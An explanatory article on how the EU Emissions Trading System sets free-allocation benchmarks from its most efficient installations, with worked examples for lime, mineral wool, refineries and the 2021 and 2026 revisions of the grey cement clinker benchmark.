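# How the EU Emissions Trading System set product benchmarks from its top ten percent of installations

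## Why the EU carbon market gives some allowances away, and by what formula

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is the carbon market of the EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It has put a price on greenhouse gases from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, and now also covers flights and shipping. Power companies have to buy most of their emission permits, called allowances, while factories get a large part of theirs free. Since 2013, the number a factory gets free has depended on a benchmark, which is a set number of allowances per tonne of a product such as cement clinker, steel or paper. The starting point for each benchmark is the average emissions per tonne of the 10% most efficient plants making that product.

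### How the market works

The legal basis for the EU carbon market is *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), which lawmakers have amended many times. An allowance is the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. Every year, the operator of each regulated plant (an "installation" in the legal text) adds up the plant's emissions, has an accredited verifier check the figure, and surrenders one allowance per tonne. An operator who comes up short pays €100 for every uncovered tonne, plus national penalties, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020), an audit of free allocation.

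The cap is the total number of allowances the EU issues in a year. Each year it falls by a set percentage of the average yearly quantity for 2008–2012, so the cut stays the same size until lawmakers change the percentage. That percentage was 1.74 from 2013 and 2.2 from 2021. It is now 4.3 and will rise to 4.4 in 2028. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a slower decline from 2031 (Dwyer 2026, *Q&A*).

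The cap applies to the market's total emissions, so no single plant has its own limit. A factory with more allowances than it needs can keep or sell the extras, and one that runs short can buy more from another factory or at auction. Suppose an allowance costs €70. An operator who can avoid a tonne of emissions for €40 will do so, while one who would have to spend €120 will buy an allowance instead. Total emissions stay under the cap either way. The actual price was about €73 in April 2026, according to S&P Global, but it varies a lot. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, noted in *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026) that the price fell 29% in three months in early 2026.

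Auctioning is the default way to allocate allowances. Since 2021, the auction share has been 57%, and most of the rest is available to industry for free. Silva (2026), in *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%*, put 2025 auction revenue at €43.2 billion.

### Free allowances by past emissions, 2005–2012

In Phase 1 (2005–2007) and Phase 2 (2008–2012), governments gave away almost all allowances. They drew up national allocation plans and based each plant's share on its historical emissions.

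Basing free allowances on past emissions puts cleaner plants at a disadvantage. In a hypothetical example, two plants each make one million tonnes of the same product a year. Plant A has an emission intensity (emissions per unit of product) of 1.0 tonne of CO2 per tonne, while Plant B has better equipment and an intensity of 0.7. If a government gives each plant allowances for 90% of its past emissions, Plant A gets 900,000 and Plant B gets 630,000. Plant A gets 270,000 more, worth nearly €20 million at €73 each, only because it polluted more. Owners who modernised before the market opened therefore received fewer allowances, and those who expected the next plan to use more recent emissions had a reason to put off modernising.

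The European Court of Auditors also found that the yearly supply of allowances exceeded emissions throughout 2005–2012. The surplus grew after 2008, when the recession cut production but plants kept receiving allowances based on busier years. Operators banked the excess, and many later covered their emissions entirely with old free allowances. The price collapsed, and early in Phase 3 (2013–2020) an allowance cost less than €3. The auditors attribute the over-allocation to the use of past emissions. This explanation is reasonable for individual plants, but the total number of allowances mattered too, because no rule for dividing them can prevent a surplus if the total is too large. The EU has since created a reserve that withdraws allowances when too many are in circulation. It is due to absorb about 190 million in the year from September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon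 market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026).

A third problem was windfall profit. A company that uses a free allowance can no longer sell it, so using it has a cost even though the company paid nothing for it. Where competition allows, the company adds that cost to its prices, and its customers pay for something it got free. Electricity producers could do this easily, and since 2013 they have received no free allowances, except for electricity from waste gases and for modernising power plants in some poorer member states.

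### Two aims in one rule

Auctioning all allowances would have prevented the windfall profits, but lawmakers kept free allocation for industry because of carbon leakage, the movement of production and its emissions to countries with weaker climate rules. A fertiliser maker that competes with imports may be unable to raise its prices to cover the cost of allowances. If it closes and a foreign plant takes over its customers, Europe loses the factory without any fall in global emissions. The Directive describes free allocation to industry as a transitional measure.

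Article 10a of the Directive also requires the Commission to set benchmarks so that allocation "provides incentives for reductions in greenhouse gas emissions and energy efficient techniques" and does not encourage anyone to emit more. The Commission must take account of the most efficient techniques, substitutes, alternative production processes, biomass and carbon capture. This wording is as old as the benchmarks and appears in the article's original text, *Transitional Community-wide rules for harmonised free allocation* (2009).

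These aims conflict. To protect every exposed plant, the EU would have to give allowances generously, even to the dirtiest plants, which have the largest carbon bills. But plants have less reason to cut emissions if their free allowances increase with their emissions. The EU compromised by giving all plants that make a product the same number of allowances per tonne of product, and basing that number on the plants that emit the least for each tonne they make.

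### The formula

The calculation runs separately for each sub-installation, the part of a plant that falls under one benchmark:

Free allocation = benchmark value × activity level × carbon-leakage factor × correction factor (× CBAM factor, for some goods)

- The benchmark value is the number of free allowances per unit of product, which the Commission derives from the average emission intensity of the 10% most efficient installations and then adjusts within legal bounds.
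- The activity level is the plant's output in a set of past years, which the authorities revise if the two-year rolling average later moves more than 15% away from it.
- The carbon-leakage factor is 100% for sectors that the EU judges to be exposed to carbon leakage, and 30% for most others until 2026, after which it drops in equal steps to zero in 2030.
- The correction factor, in full the cross-sectoral correction factor, is a uniform percentage that scales down all claims if together they exceed the amount available.
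- The CBAM factor shrinks free allocation for goods under the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a carbon charge on certain imports, from 97.5% of the calculated amount in 2026 to 51.5% in 2030 and nothing from 2034.

There are 52 product benchmarks. Where none fits, one of two fallback benchmarks sets the number of allowances per terajoule of heat or fuel, and the activity level is measured as energy. The correction factor was 100% throughout 2021–2025, so it did not change allocations, as López Hernández explains in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. Separately from the formula, an operator that ignores the recommendations of a mandatory energy audit can lose 20% of its allocation, unless the recommended investments would be disproportionately expensive or take more than three years to pay back.

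If the benchmark value is 0.8 allowances per tonne of product, the sector counts as exposed, and the correction factor is 100%, Plants A and B each get 0.8 × 1,000,000 × 100% × 100% = 800,000 free allowances.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Output (tonnes) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 1,000,000 | 700,000 |
| Free allowances | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Balance | 200,000 to buy | 100,000 to sell |
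| Value at €73 | costs €14.6 million | earns €7.3 million |

If the product came under CBAM, each plant would get 780,000 allowances in 2026 and, with everything else unchanged, 412,000 in 2030. If the sector did not count as exposed, each would get 240,000 in 2026.

The formula does not include a plant's own emissions. They helped determine the plant's place in the ranking used to set the benchmark, but once the benchmark is fixed, emitting more or less does not change how many free allowances the plant gets. Under the old rule, which gave plants free allowances for 90% of their past emissions, Plant A would have had to buy 100,000 allowances and Plant B 70,000, leaving Plant B only about €2.2 million better off than Plant A. Under the benchmark, Plant B is €21.9 million better off.

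Plant B's advantage would also be €21.9 million if both plants had to buy every allowance at auction, since it emits 300,000 tonnes less and each tonne costs €73. The advantage therefore comes from the carbon price. Allocation by past emissions removed most of it, and the benchmark restores it without adding to it, because both plants receive free allowances worth the same amount.

### A benchmark is not an emission limit

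A benchmark determines how much of its emissions a plant can cover with free allowances, but it does not limit how much the plant may emit. Plant A emits a quarter more per tonne than the benchmark value, and it could legally emit twice as much if its owner bought the allowances. The benchmark does not limit output either. If Plant A expands by half, its free allocation eventually grows by half too. The European Court of Auditors pointed out that industrial emissions can therefore rise even while emissions per tonne fall.

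A plant gets free allowances for all its emissions if its emissions per unit of product are at or below the benchmark value and no other factor reduces its allocation. López Hernández writes that only the 10% most efficient plants get their full allocation free, but the group can be smaller or larger than that. The benchmark starts as an average over the top tenth, so some plants in that tenth will usually have higher emissions than the benchmark. The legal limits on revisions can then move the value away from that average.

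### How much the EU gives away

The European Commission estimates that, with the benchmark values for 2026–2030, free allowances will cover around 75% of industry's emissions on average (*Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation*, 2026). *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), a fact sheet from the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, values the free allocation at tens of billions of euros a year. Total auction revenue is of the same order of magnitude.

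Free allocation is shrinking, but at different rates for different industries. It fell by an average of more than 16% between 2021 and 2026, according to López Hernández. Goods under CBAM, the EU's border carbon charge, accounted for about 54% of free allocation in 2021–2025. Their producers will lose some 211 million free allowances by 2030 as the charge is phased in, according to Silva's *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension* (2026). At €73 each, those allowances are worth about €15 billion. But governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed in November 2026 to add roughly 121 million free allowances for industries that depend on the heat and fuel benchmarks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). The deal still needs formal approval.

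### What it would mean to reward cleaner plants

When it presented the new values, the European Commission stated that benchmarks "reward the most efficient installations". This holds in the invented case, where Plant B ends the year with allowances to sell and Plant A has to buy more. But that case assumed that Plant B does the same job as Plant A with better equipment, and a real plant can have a low emission intensity for other reasons. It may buy electricity or a half-finished material whose emissions occur on someone else's site, or it may burn wood, for which operators do not have to surrender allowances. Such a plant can benefit from the benchmark because of where its emissions boundary is drawn or how its fuel is counted, even if its equipment is no more efficient.

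If a benchmark value lags behind a fast-improving industry, nearly every plant has allowances to spare, even the laggards, and the benchmark does little to set the leaders apart. Free allowances also reward a plant that was already clean without changing anything. To meet the Directive's aim of creating an incentive, the allowances at stake must have led some owner to build or rebuild a plant differently. Assessing that incentive for each product means finding out whether the top-ranked plants got there by emitting less for the same work, and whether the ranking led others to do the same.

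## How the first 54 benchmarks were derived in 2011

In April 2009, lawmakers amended the Directive to replace national allocation plans with benchmarks and chose 2007 and 2008 as the years for identifying the most efficient 10% of installations. They left most other choices to the European Commission, which had until the end of 2010 to decide which products would get a benchmark, what counted as the same product, and how to collect the data.

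The Commission began collecting data in February 2009. It also hired the consultancy Ecofys and the German research institutes Fraunhofer ISI and Öko-Institut to draft a method, and they published their study in November 2009. During 2009 and 2010 the Commission held five large meetings and about 100 smaller ones with industry and other interested parties, according to its *Impact Assessment* (2011), a staff paper on the choices the Directive had left open. The staff finished a version of that paper in October 2010, and members of the European Parliament received an explanatory note in February 2011, according to the document list in the Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*.

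The European Commission adopted the final rules, Decision 2011/278/EU, on 27 April 2011, four months late. They contained 52 product benchmarks plus one for heat and one for fuel. Governments then had until 30 September to work out each plant's allocation and send the results to the Commission for checking.

### Choosing 52 products

European factories make too many products for each to have its own benchmark. The Commission chose products by their emissions, the number of plants making them, and how uniform they were. Products with tiny emissions do not justify the work, a ranking of two or three plants provides little information, and comparing emissions per tonne is fair only if the plants make much the same product.

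In the chemical industry, the emissions covered by each additional benchmark fell quickly. Eichhammer (2009) ranked chemical products by emissions in *Benchmarking als Methode der Zuteilung von Zertifikaten*, a slide deck presented for the consortium in Vienna. Eight product groups, from nitric acid down to carbon black, caused about 80% of the total. Glyoxal and glyoxylic acid ranked last, with 0.2%, and did not make the final list. Across all industries, the consortium then expected to need between 45 and 63 benchmarks to cover more than 80% of roughly 880 million tonnes of emissions. The Commission's staff later estimated that about 50 product benchmarks covered around 75% of industrial emissions.

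Each product also needed a precise definition, including where in the factory the operator measures it. For aluminium, the European Commission's *Guidance Document n°9 on the harmonized free allocation methodology for the EU-ETS* (2011) places the measurement point between the electrolysis cells and the holding furnace, before workers add alloys or recycled metal. Measuring later could give the plant allowances for metal it had only remelted.

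Half-finished materials caused another problem, because the EU could allocate allowances twice for the same emissions. Makers of vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, first produce ethylene dichloride, and the vinyl chloride benchmark covers both steps. A separate plant that makes only ethylene dichloride therefore gets no allowances for it unless the authorities deduct the same number from the vinyl chloride producer.

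### One benchmark per product

The Commission set one value for each product, regardless of a plant's technology, fuel, raw material or location. Products that directly replace each other had to share a benchmark. The consortium had also ruled out corrections for a plant's size, age or climate. The Commission reasoned that special treatment would "distort comparative advantages in carbon efficiency" across the EU economy. By this reasoning, a plant should not get extra allowances because its process is dirty.

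The European Lime Association and Ecofys disagreed over how many free allowances lime kilns should get for the fuel they burn. Heated limestone gives off 0.785 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of lime in any kiln, and burning the fuel adds between 0.1 and 0.8 tonnes. The industry had about 551 vertical kilns and 46 horizontal ones, and the horizontal kilns generally need more heat. According to the lime report in Ecofys' *Methodology for the free allocation of emission allowances in the EU ETS* (2009), the association wanted 0.279 allowances per tonne of lime for the fuel burned in vertical kilns and 0.432 for horizontal ones. Ecofys proposed 0.2 for both.

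Suppose a plant makes 100,000 tonnes of lime a year in a horizontal kiln. The association's proposal would give it 121,700 allowances, including the 0.785 per tonne for chemistry. If the owner switched to a vertical kiln, which emits less, the allocation would eventually drop to 106,400, a loss of 15,300 allowances. Under Ecofys's single value of 0.985, the plant would get 98,500 with either kiln, so the owner would keep the full benefit of the switch.

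The association argued that without horizontal kilns, some of a quarry's output might go to waste, because vertical kilns need fairly large stones while horizontal kilns can take small ones. In its example, about 38% of the prepared stone was usable only in horizontal kilns. Ecofys replied that small stones have other uses, and that American producers favour horizontal kilns mainly for economies of scale. A special benchmark would therefore reward these kilns even where they did not prevent waste. Ecofys also expected the two kiln types to differ by less than 20% in total emissions per tonne, which it considered too little to justify a second benchmark. The Commission followed its advice and set one benchmark for lime.

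The European Commission reported that the sugar industry and a few countries that burned a lot of coal wanted separate benchmarks for each fuel, with more free allowances for coal users. The Commission refused because the Directive called for benchmarks on products, not inputs.

The rule still did not settle what counted as a single product. In the mineral wool report of the same 2009 study, Ecofys proposed one benchmark for glass wool and stone wool, since builders can use either for most insulation. But stone wool withstands fire better and glass wool is lighter, and Ecofys accepted that two benchmarks could be justified if the uses that depend on these differences proved important enough. The best tenth of stone wool plants emitted an average of 0.63 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product, including emissions from purchased electricity, and the best tenth of glass wool plants emitted 0.77.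 The proposed joint benchmark was 0.664, about 14% lower than a separate benchmark for glass wool would have been and 5% higher than one for stone wool.

The Commission set one benchmark for mineral wool but separate benchmarks for grey and white cement clinker and for coloured and colourless glass bottles. An industry that could not get a benchmark for its technology could still gain from a narrow definition of its product.

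### Who supplied the data

To rank plants by emissions per tonne, the Commission needed data on their emissions and output. Most plants had reported verified emissions since 2005, but no EU rule had required them to report production. Eichhammer warned in October 2009 that the EU's emissions registry was not enough to build the rankings, that no legal framework for gathering the missing data was planned, and that some sectors were far ahead of others.

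The Commission therefore relied on data that companies volunteered. European industry associations asked their members for figures on 2007 and 2008. Each sector wrote a "rule book" for its members on what to count and how, following Commission guidance. Independent verifiers checked the figures "to the extent necessary", according to the Commission. Consultants approached plants that the associations had missed, and national authorities added their own data. The Commission and its consultants then checked whether the rule books followed the method and whether the resulting values were plausible.

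This worked much better in some industries than in others. The mineral wool association gathered figures from 73 plants and production lines, which made about 88% of the EU's output. Five companies made almost all the mineral wool in Europe, so figures for single plants were commercially sensitive. The association showed the plant-by-plant ranking only to Ecofys and let it publish only a straight line fitted through the points. It also offered independent verifiers access under confidentiality agreements.

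Ecofys asked the lime association to update the emissions per tonne it had published for 2006, in a study covering 91% of production. The association declined and offered figures on energy use instead. Its consultant said some results were lower than the chemistry allowed, apparently because certain plants had reported poorly burned material as lime. The consultant said it could not challenge the companies' declarations. Ecofys estimated its provisional value from the 2006 study and recommended recalculating it with data for the right years.

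### From a curve to a number

A benchmark curve plots each plant's emission intensity, from lowest to highest. The 10% of plants with the lowest intensity set the starting value for the benchmark. For mineral wool, that was seven of 73 plants or production lines.

The average is an arithmetic mean, in which every plant counts equally, however much it produces. Take a hypothetical product with 30 plants, of which the three cleanest look like this:

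| Plant | Output (tonnes) | Emission intensity (tonnes of CO2 per tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50,000 | 0.70 |
| Second | 1,000,000 | 0.76 |
| Third | 1,000,000 | 0.82 |

The arithmetic mean is (0.70 + 0.76 + 0.82) ÷ 3 = 0.76. If the analyst weighted each plant by its output, the result would be about 0.79, because the small first plant would hardly count. The choice matters in an industry such as mineral wool, where the largest plant made 60 times as much as the smallest, because with an arithmetic mean a small plant with an unusual process can lower the benchmark for everyone.

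It matters even more where few plants exist. With 20 plants, two set the value. With fewer than ten, the best tenth is less than one plant, so the average can be little more than the best plant's own figure. The Commission preferred products with many plants, which reduced such cases but did not rule them out. Where data were thin, it could also merge similar products (as with mineral wool), borrow a value from another benchmark, or use technical literature.

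For some products, the analysts had to adjust the emissions figures before ranking the plants. Mineral wool producers can melt raw materials with fuel or electricity. Ranked by on-site emissions alone, electric furnaces would have taken all three top places for glass wool and three of the top four for stone wool. Ecofys therefore added an estimate for emissions from electricity, using 0.465 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. Because the Directive bars free allowances for electricity, each plant's allocation then had to be multiplied by the share of its emissions that occurs on site. A plant with two thirds of its emissions on site would get two thirds of 0.664 allowances per tonne, or about 0.44. The Commission used this approach for several products where fuel and electricity can replace each other.

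Oil refineries make many products at once, and no two have the same equipment, so the Commission measured their output in an artificial product, the "CO2 weighted tonne" (CWT). Each type of processing unit has a factor that expresses how much CO2 it typically emits compared with basic crude oil distillation. A refinery's output in CWT is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by its factor. For example, a refinery that distils 10 million tonnes of crude (factor 1) and puts 2 million tonnes through a unit with a factor of 5 has an output of 20 million CWT. If it emits 600,000 tonnes of CO2, its intensity is 0.030 tonnes of CO2 per CWT, slightly above the benchmark of 0.0295. CONCAWE's *Developing a methodology for an EU refining industry CO2 emissions benchmark* (2012) describes how that organisation proposed the method on behalf of refiners, building on a concept from the consultancy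 Solomon Associates.

### How many values came from a ranking

In its 2011 impact assessment, the Commission's staff wrote that setting product benchmarks was a matter of collecting facts, "leaving no room for discretion". That was an overstatement. The European Commission's *Update of benchmark values for the years 2021* (2021) sorts the original 54 benchmarks by origin:

| Origin of the value | Number | Examples |
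|---|---|---|
| Curve of actual plants | 43 | Mineral wool, lime, refinery products |
| Technical literature | 7 | Coke, newsprint, heat |
| Another benchmark | 4 | Hydrogen, coated fine paper |

For 14 of the 43 curves, the associations counted only plants that made a single product, because nobody could reliably divide a mixed plant's emissions among its products. The 2011 Decision names only 12 such benchmarks, including lime, bricks, glass bottles and several kinds of paper. Excluding mixed plants kept unreliable estimates out of the figures but made the samples smaller, since many lime kilns, for instance, switch between ordinary lime and dolime, which is high in magnesium. To guard against odd results, the Commission compared these values with published figures for the most efficient techniques.

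The Commission used values from the literature where companies had supplied no data or had not followed the method. These values came mainly from the EU's reference documents on best available techniques, which describe what good equipment in each industry can achieve. They cover heat, fuel, coke, hot metal (the molten iron from a blast furnace), newsprint, recovered paper pulp, and a group of mechanical and sulphite pulps. The analysts converted the energy that a good plant should need into emissions, aiming for the level that the best tenth of installations would have reached.

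Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Coke ovens give off gases that other plants burn as fuel, and the analyst has to decide which plant to assign the resulting emissions to. The consortium's provisional value for coke was 0.090 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, according to *EUにおけるベンチマーク策定の検討*, an overview of the EU's plans by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The final value was 0.286, more than three times as high. The Commission had decided to count much of the carbon in waste gases towards the product whose manufacture creates them, which may explain most of the increase.

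The Commission borrowed four values from other benchmarks to treat competitors equally. Refineries and chemical plants both make hydrogen, synthesis gas and aromatics (a family of chemicals that includes benzene), so the Commission derived those three values from the refinery benchmark. It based the fourth, for coated fine paper, on another benchmark.

Eleven of the 54 values came from engineers' estimates or from figures for other products, rather than from a ranking of the plants concerned. In the Commission's preliminary figures for 2021, these 11 benchmarks accounted for about 246 million of the 546 million free allowances given out under all 54, or 45%. Hot metal alone accounted for 20%, and heat for 15%.

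### The heat and fuel benchmarks

The heat benchmark, one of the two fallbacks, applies where a factory uses steam, hot water or another measurable carrier of heat. Its original value was 62.3 allowances per terajoule of heat. Burning natural gas emits 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule of energy released, so a boiler with an efficiency of 90% emits 56.1 ÷ 0.9 = 62.3 tonnes per terajoule of usable heat.

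The European Commission had considered six values:

| Tonnes of CO2 per terajoule of heat | Basis |
|---|---|
| 75.2 | Estimated average of all plants in the carbon market |
| 62.3 | Natural gas and a 90% efficient boiler |
| 60.3 | Natural gas and a 93% efficient boiler |
| 56.1 | The 62.3 value, less 10% for progress expected by 2020 |
| 6.4 | Estimated average of the cleanest 10% |
| 0 | Biomass only |

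The staff wrote that the heat benchmark should be about as strict as the general rule, but that rule would have given 6.4, roughly a tenth of the value chosen, because the cleanest heat producers burned mostly waste gases and biomass, which counts as zero emissions. In the Decision, the Commission justified basing the benchmark on natural gas because the fuel was widely available and "second-best" for the climate, and also cited transparency and simplicity. District heating companies had lobbied against assuming a 93% efficient boiler, which they called unrealistic. The chosen value was still about 17% below the estimated average for all plants.

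The fuel benchmark applies where a flame heats the material directly, as in a furnace or dryer, so plants cannot meter the heat. It equals the emission factor of natural gas, 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule of fuel. The staff estimated the average for all plants at 58.5, so meeting the benchmark required an average improvement of only 4%. A strict ranking would have put the benchmark close to zero, again because of biomass.

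Emissions from chemical reactions that no benchmark covers, about 1% of industrial emissions, remained under the old system. For these, a plant gets free allowances for 97% of its past emissions. The Commission chose this 3% cut after its staff had analysed a cut of 11.31% as an alternative to no cut.

Countries that relied on coal considered the natural gas standard too strict. Poland asked the EU's General Court to annul the Decision (case T-370/11), arguing in part that the choice of gas unfairly disadvantaged coal users. The court dismissed the case in March 2013. Steelmakers separately challenged the hot metal benchmark.

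### Could the industries have tilted the rankings?

Industry associations have an interest in high benchmarks, because a higher benchmark gives every member more free allowances. In 2009 and 2010 the associations wrote the rule books, collected the figures and, for refineries, proposed the measure to be used. Japan's Ministry of the Environment noted that the consortium's provisional values rested mostly on the associations' data and needed further scrutiny.

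Inventing emissions figures would have been difficult because governments already held verified ones for most plants. Output figures and the division of emissions within a plant were easier to distort, and the selection of plants was easier still to influence. The cleanest tenth of plants set the benchmark, so omitting a few very clean plants raises it, while omitting dirty ones has little effect. Participation was voluntary, so a missing plant might look like an ordinary gap in the data. The Commission's most useful protection against this was probably its own search for plants that the associations had missed.

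In its counterproposal, the lime association removed every vertical kiln that reported using less than 3.4 gigajoules of energy per tonne, arguing that no kiln making proper lime could use less. The best tenth of the remaining kilns averaged 3.47, so the cut-off largely determined the result. The exclusion may well have been justified, given the signs of misreported products, but an outsider could not have checked it without data from each kiln. Ecofys agreed that wrongly classified kilns should be removed from the ranking, but wanted written reasons for each one.

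For the first revision, governments had to submit verified figures for 2016 and 2017, and the Commission examined around 300 installations in detail. These data offer a partial test of whether the associations had badly inflated the first values. If they had, the new averages for the best tenth should be far lower. The averages were 5% lower for sintered ore (iron ore prepared for the blast furnace), 14% lower for refinery products and 26% lower for ordinary steel from electric furnaces. All three original values came from curves, though the Commission had corrected the one for sintered ore with figures from the literature. Improvements of that size are plausible over nine years, so there is little sign of gross inflation in these cases, although the steel figure leaves more room for doubt.

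Values from the literature were not clearly more reliable than data from industry associations. The new average for hot metal almost matched the original benchmark, but the new average for coke was about half the original, at 0.144 tonnes against 0.286. Coke ovens are unlikely to have improved that much in nine years. More likely, the original estimate was too high or the two calculations treated waste gases differently.

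## Grey cement clinker: the revision formula worked through on 191 kilns

Cement producers heat limestone and other minerals in a kiln until they form hard lumps called clinker, then grind the clinker with other ingredients to make cement. Most of the emissions come from the kiln. As in lime production, the limestone itself releases part of them, a little over half a tonne of CO2 per tonne of clinker.

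Grey clinker, the ordinary kind, is a good example for following the benchmark revisions of 2021 and 2026. The European Commission had usable data from all 191 plants for the first revision, whereas it had to leave out 8 of 90 refineries. Electricity does not enter the calculation. The plants are also fairly alike. In 2016/2017 the median plant emitted 0.816 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, 13% more than the average of the best tenth (0.722), compared with a gap of 38% for lime.

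### The revision formula

The first benchmark value for grey clinker, 0.766 allowances per tonne, reflected the best plants of 2007/2008. For later periods the Commission does not simply replace it with a newer average. It calculates how fast the best tenth has improved and extends that trend into the period when the new value will apply:

1. Take the average emission intensity of the 10% most efficient plants in two recent years.
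2. Work out the percentage fall from the 2007/2008 value and divide it by the number of years between. This gives the annual reduction rate.
3. Multiply the rate by the number of years from 2007/2008 to roughly the middle of the new period.
4. If the total cut is outside the legal bounds, use the nearest bound.

In one line:

New value = start × (1 − k × (1 − top-10% average ÷ start))

Here k is the number of years projected divided by the number of years observed. The Commission set out the first revision in Implementing Regulation 2021/447 and the second in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026).

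| | 2021–2025 | 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of the plant data | 2016 and 2017 | 2021 and 2022 |
| k | 15/9 | 20/14 |
| Smallest and largest total cut | 3% and 24% | 6% and 50% |
| Top-10% average, grey clinker | 0.722 | 0.689 |
| Benchmark value, grey clinker | 0.693 | 0.656 |

For 2021–2025, the fall from 0.766 to 0.722 is 5.74%. Multiplying that by 15/9 gives 9.57%, and cutting 0.766 by 9.57% gives 0.693. The Commission gives the cut as 9.5%, probably because of rounding. For 2026–2030, the fall from 0.766 to 0.689 is 10.05%. Multiplying that by 20/14 gives 14.36%, which reduces 0.766 to 0.656.

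Both calculations start from 0.766, so the second revision replaces the first rather than building on it. Under this method, the lime benchmark fell from 0.725 to 0.693 even though the average for the best tenth of lime plants rose from 0.746 in 2016/2017 to 0.771 in 2021/2022. The 24% limit had kept the first revised value well above the value implied by the trend, about 0.61. The second calculation again compared the plants with the original 0.954, but its limit was loose enough for the full cut to apply.

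Neither bound affected grey clinker. To reach the 50% limit, the best tenth would have had to average 0.498 by 2021/2022, which is less than the limestone alone gives off. White clinker, which goes into white cement, received the minimum 3% cut in the first revision because its best plants had improved by only 1.4% in nine years, a trend that implied a cut of 2.4%. Nitric acid and some other products improved fast enough for the upper bounds to apply.

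The Commission adopted the first regulation in March 2021 and the second in June 2026, each after the period it governs had begun. Plant owners therefore started each period without knowing exactly how many free allowances they would get.

### Why the value is below the average of the best tenth

The 2021–2025 value was 0.029 below the average the best tenth achieved in 2016/2017, and the 2026–2030 value is 0.033 below the average for 2021/2022. Both are lower because the formula estimates the best tenth's average for a later period, 2022/2023 in the first revision and 2027/2028 in the second. A value equal to the 2016/2017 average would have been up to eight years out of date by 2025, and in an improving industry it would have become easier to meet every year.

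The first estimate, that the best tenth of kilns would average 0.693 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker in 2022/2023, was close. They had already averaged 0.689 a year earlier. The benchmark looked stricter than the best plants' performance when the Commission calculated it, but it was slightly lenient after two years in force. The best plants' emissions had fallen by about 0.005 tonnes per tonne of clinker each year until 2016/2017, and by nearly 0.007 each year afterwards.

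The second estimate is more doubtful because a straight-line projection doesn't account for the CO2 released from limestone. At 0.689 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, only about 0.16 tonnes come from fuel. To average 0.656 by 2027/2028, the best tenth of kilns would have to cut those fuel emissions by about a fifth in six years, unless some of them start capturing CO2. This is possible because kilns can burn biomass or waste that is partly biomass, but each cut leaves fewer fuel emissions to remove.

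### What three kilns would pay

Suppose three plants have one kiln each, and each kiln makes one million tonnes of grey clinker a year, the same output used to calculate its allocation. Kiln A emits as much per tonne as the best tenth of kilns did on average in 2016/2017, Kiln B matches the median for those years, and Kiln C is well above the median at 0.95 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. Grey clinker is on the carbon-leakage list, so each kiln gets the full benchmark amount, before the reduction for goods under CBAM. The allowance price is again €73.

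| | Kiln A | Kiln B | Kiln C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 722,000 | 816,000 | 950,000 |
| Allowances to buy at a benchmark of 0.693 | 29,000 | 123,000 | 257,000 |
| Yearly cost | €2.1 million | €9.0 million | €18.8 million |
| Allowances to buy at a benchmark of 0.656 | 66,000 | 160,000 | 294,000 |
| Yearly cost | €4.8 million | €11.7 million | €21.5 million |

Even Kiln A has to buy some allowances, but they cost it only about €2 per tonne of clinker under the first value and €5 under the second. Each kiln loses 37,000 free allowances under the revision, whatever it emits, so every owner's costs rise by €2.7 million and the cost difference between Kilns A and C stays at €16.6 million.

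The industry as a whole had a modest shortfall of free allowances in 2021. The 191 plants together emitted an average of 105.3 million tonnes a year in 2016/2017, and the Commission's preliminary figures put their free allocation for 2021 at 90.1 million allowances, enough to cover about 86% of those emissions.

### Whether a clean kiln lowers its own benchmark

Improving a kiln that is already in the best tenth lowers the average, and so the next benchmark, but the owner still saves far more allowances than it loses. With 191 plants, the best tenth has 19 members, so each has little influence on the average. Suppose Kiln A cuts its intensity by 0.1, from 0.722 to 0.622, in time for the years that the Commission measures. The average of the 19 plants falls by 0.1 ÷ 19, or about 0.0053. With k at 20/14, the benchmark falls by about 0.0075. Kiln A saves 100,000 allowances a year through lower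 emissions and loses about 7,500 free ones.

A company with many plants gains less from improving one kiln, because a lower benchmark reduces the free allocation of all its plants. The industry made about 130 million tonnes of clinker a year in 2016/2017. A group that made a tenth of that would lose nearly 100,000 free allowances across its plants, almost as many as the improved kiln saves. But the saving begins as soon as the kiln runs better, while the benchmark falls only at the next revision, and an upgrade finished in 2023 came too late to affect the benchmark before 2031. A group can also avoid the loss by modernising its worse kilns first, because they do not count towards the average unless they enter the best tenth.

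The owner of a single plant also faces this problem when few plants make the product. White clinker had 12 plants in the first revision, so the best tenth is roughly one plant. If that plant cut its emissions by 0.1 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, the average would fall by about 0.1 and the benchmark by about 0.14, because the formula extrapolates the improvement into later years. The plant would eventually lose more free allowances than it saved by cutting emissions, and competitors that had made no cuts would lose the same number per tonne of clinker.

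### The production thresholds of 2013–2020

A kiln's free allocation also depends on its activity level. In Phase 3, this was the median yearly output of either 2005–2008 or 2009–2010, whichever was higher. For most cement plants these were years of strong demand. The financial crisis then halved cement consumption in several countries, and a fixed allocation would have given idle plants large surpluses. Lawmakers therefore linked allocation to recent output through three thresholds:

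| Output as a share of the historical level | Share of the full allocation in the next year |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 100% |
| 25% to just under 50% | 50% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 25% |
| Under 10% | None |

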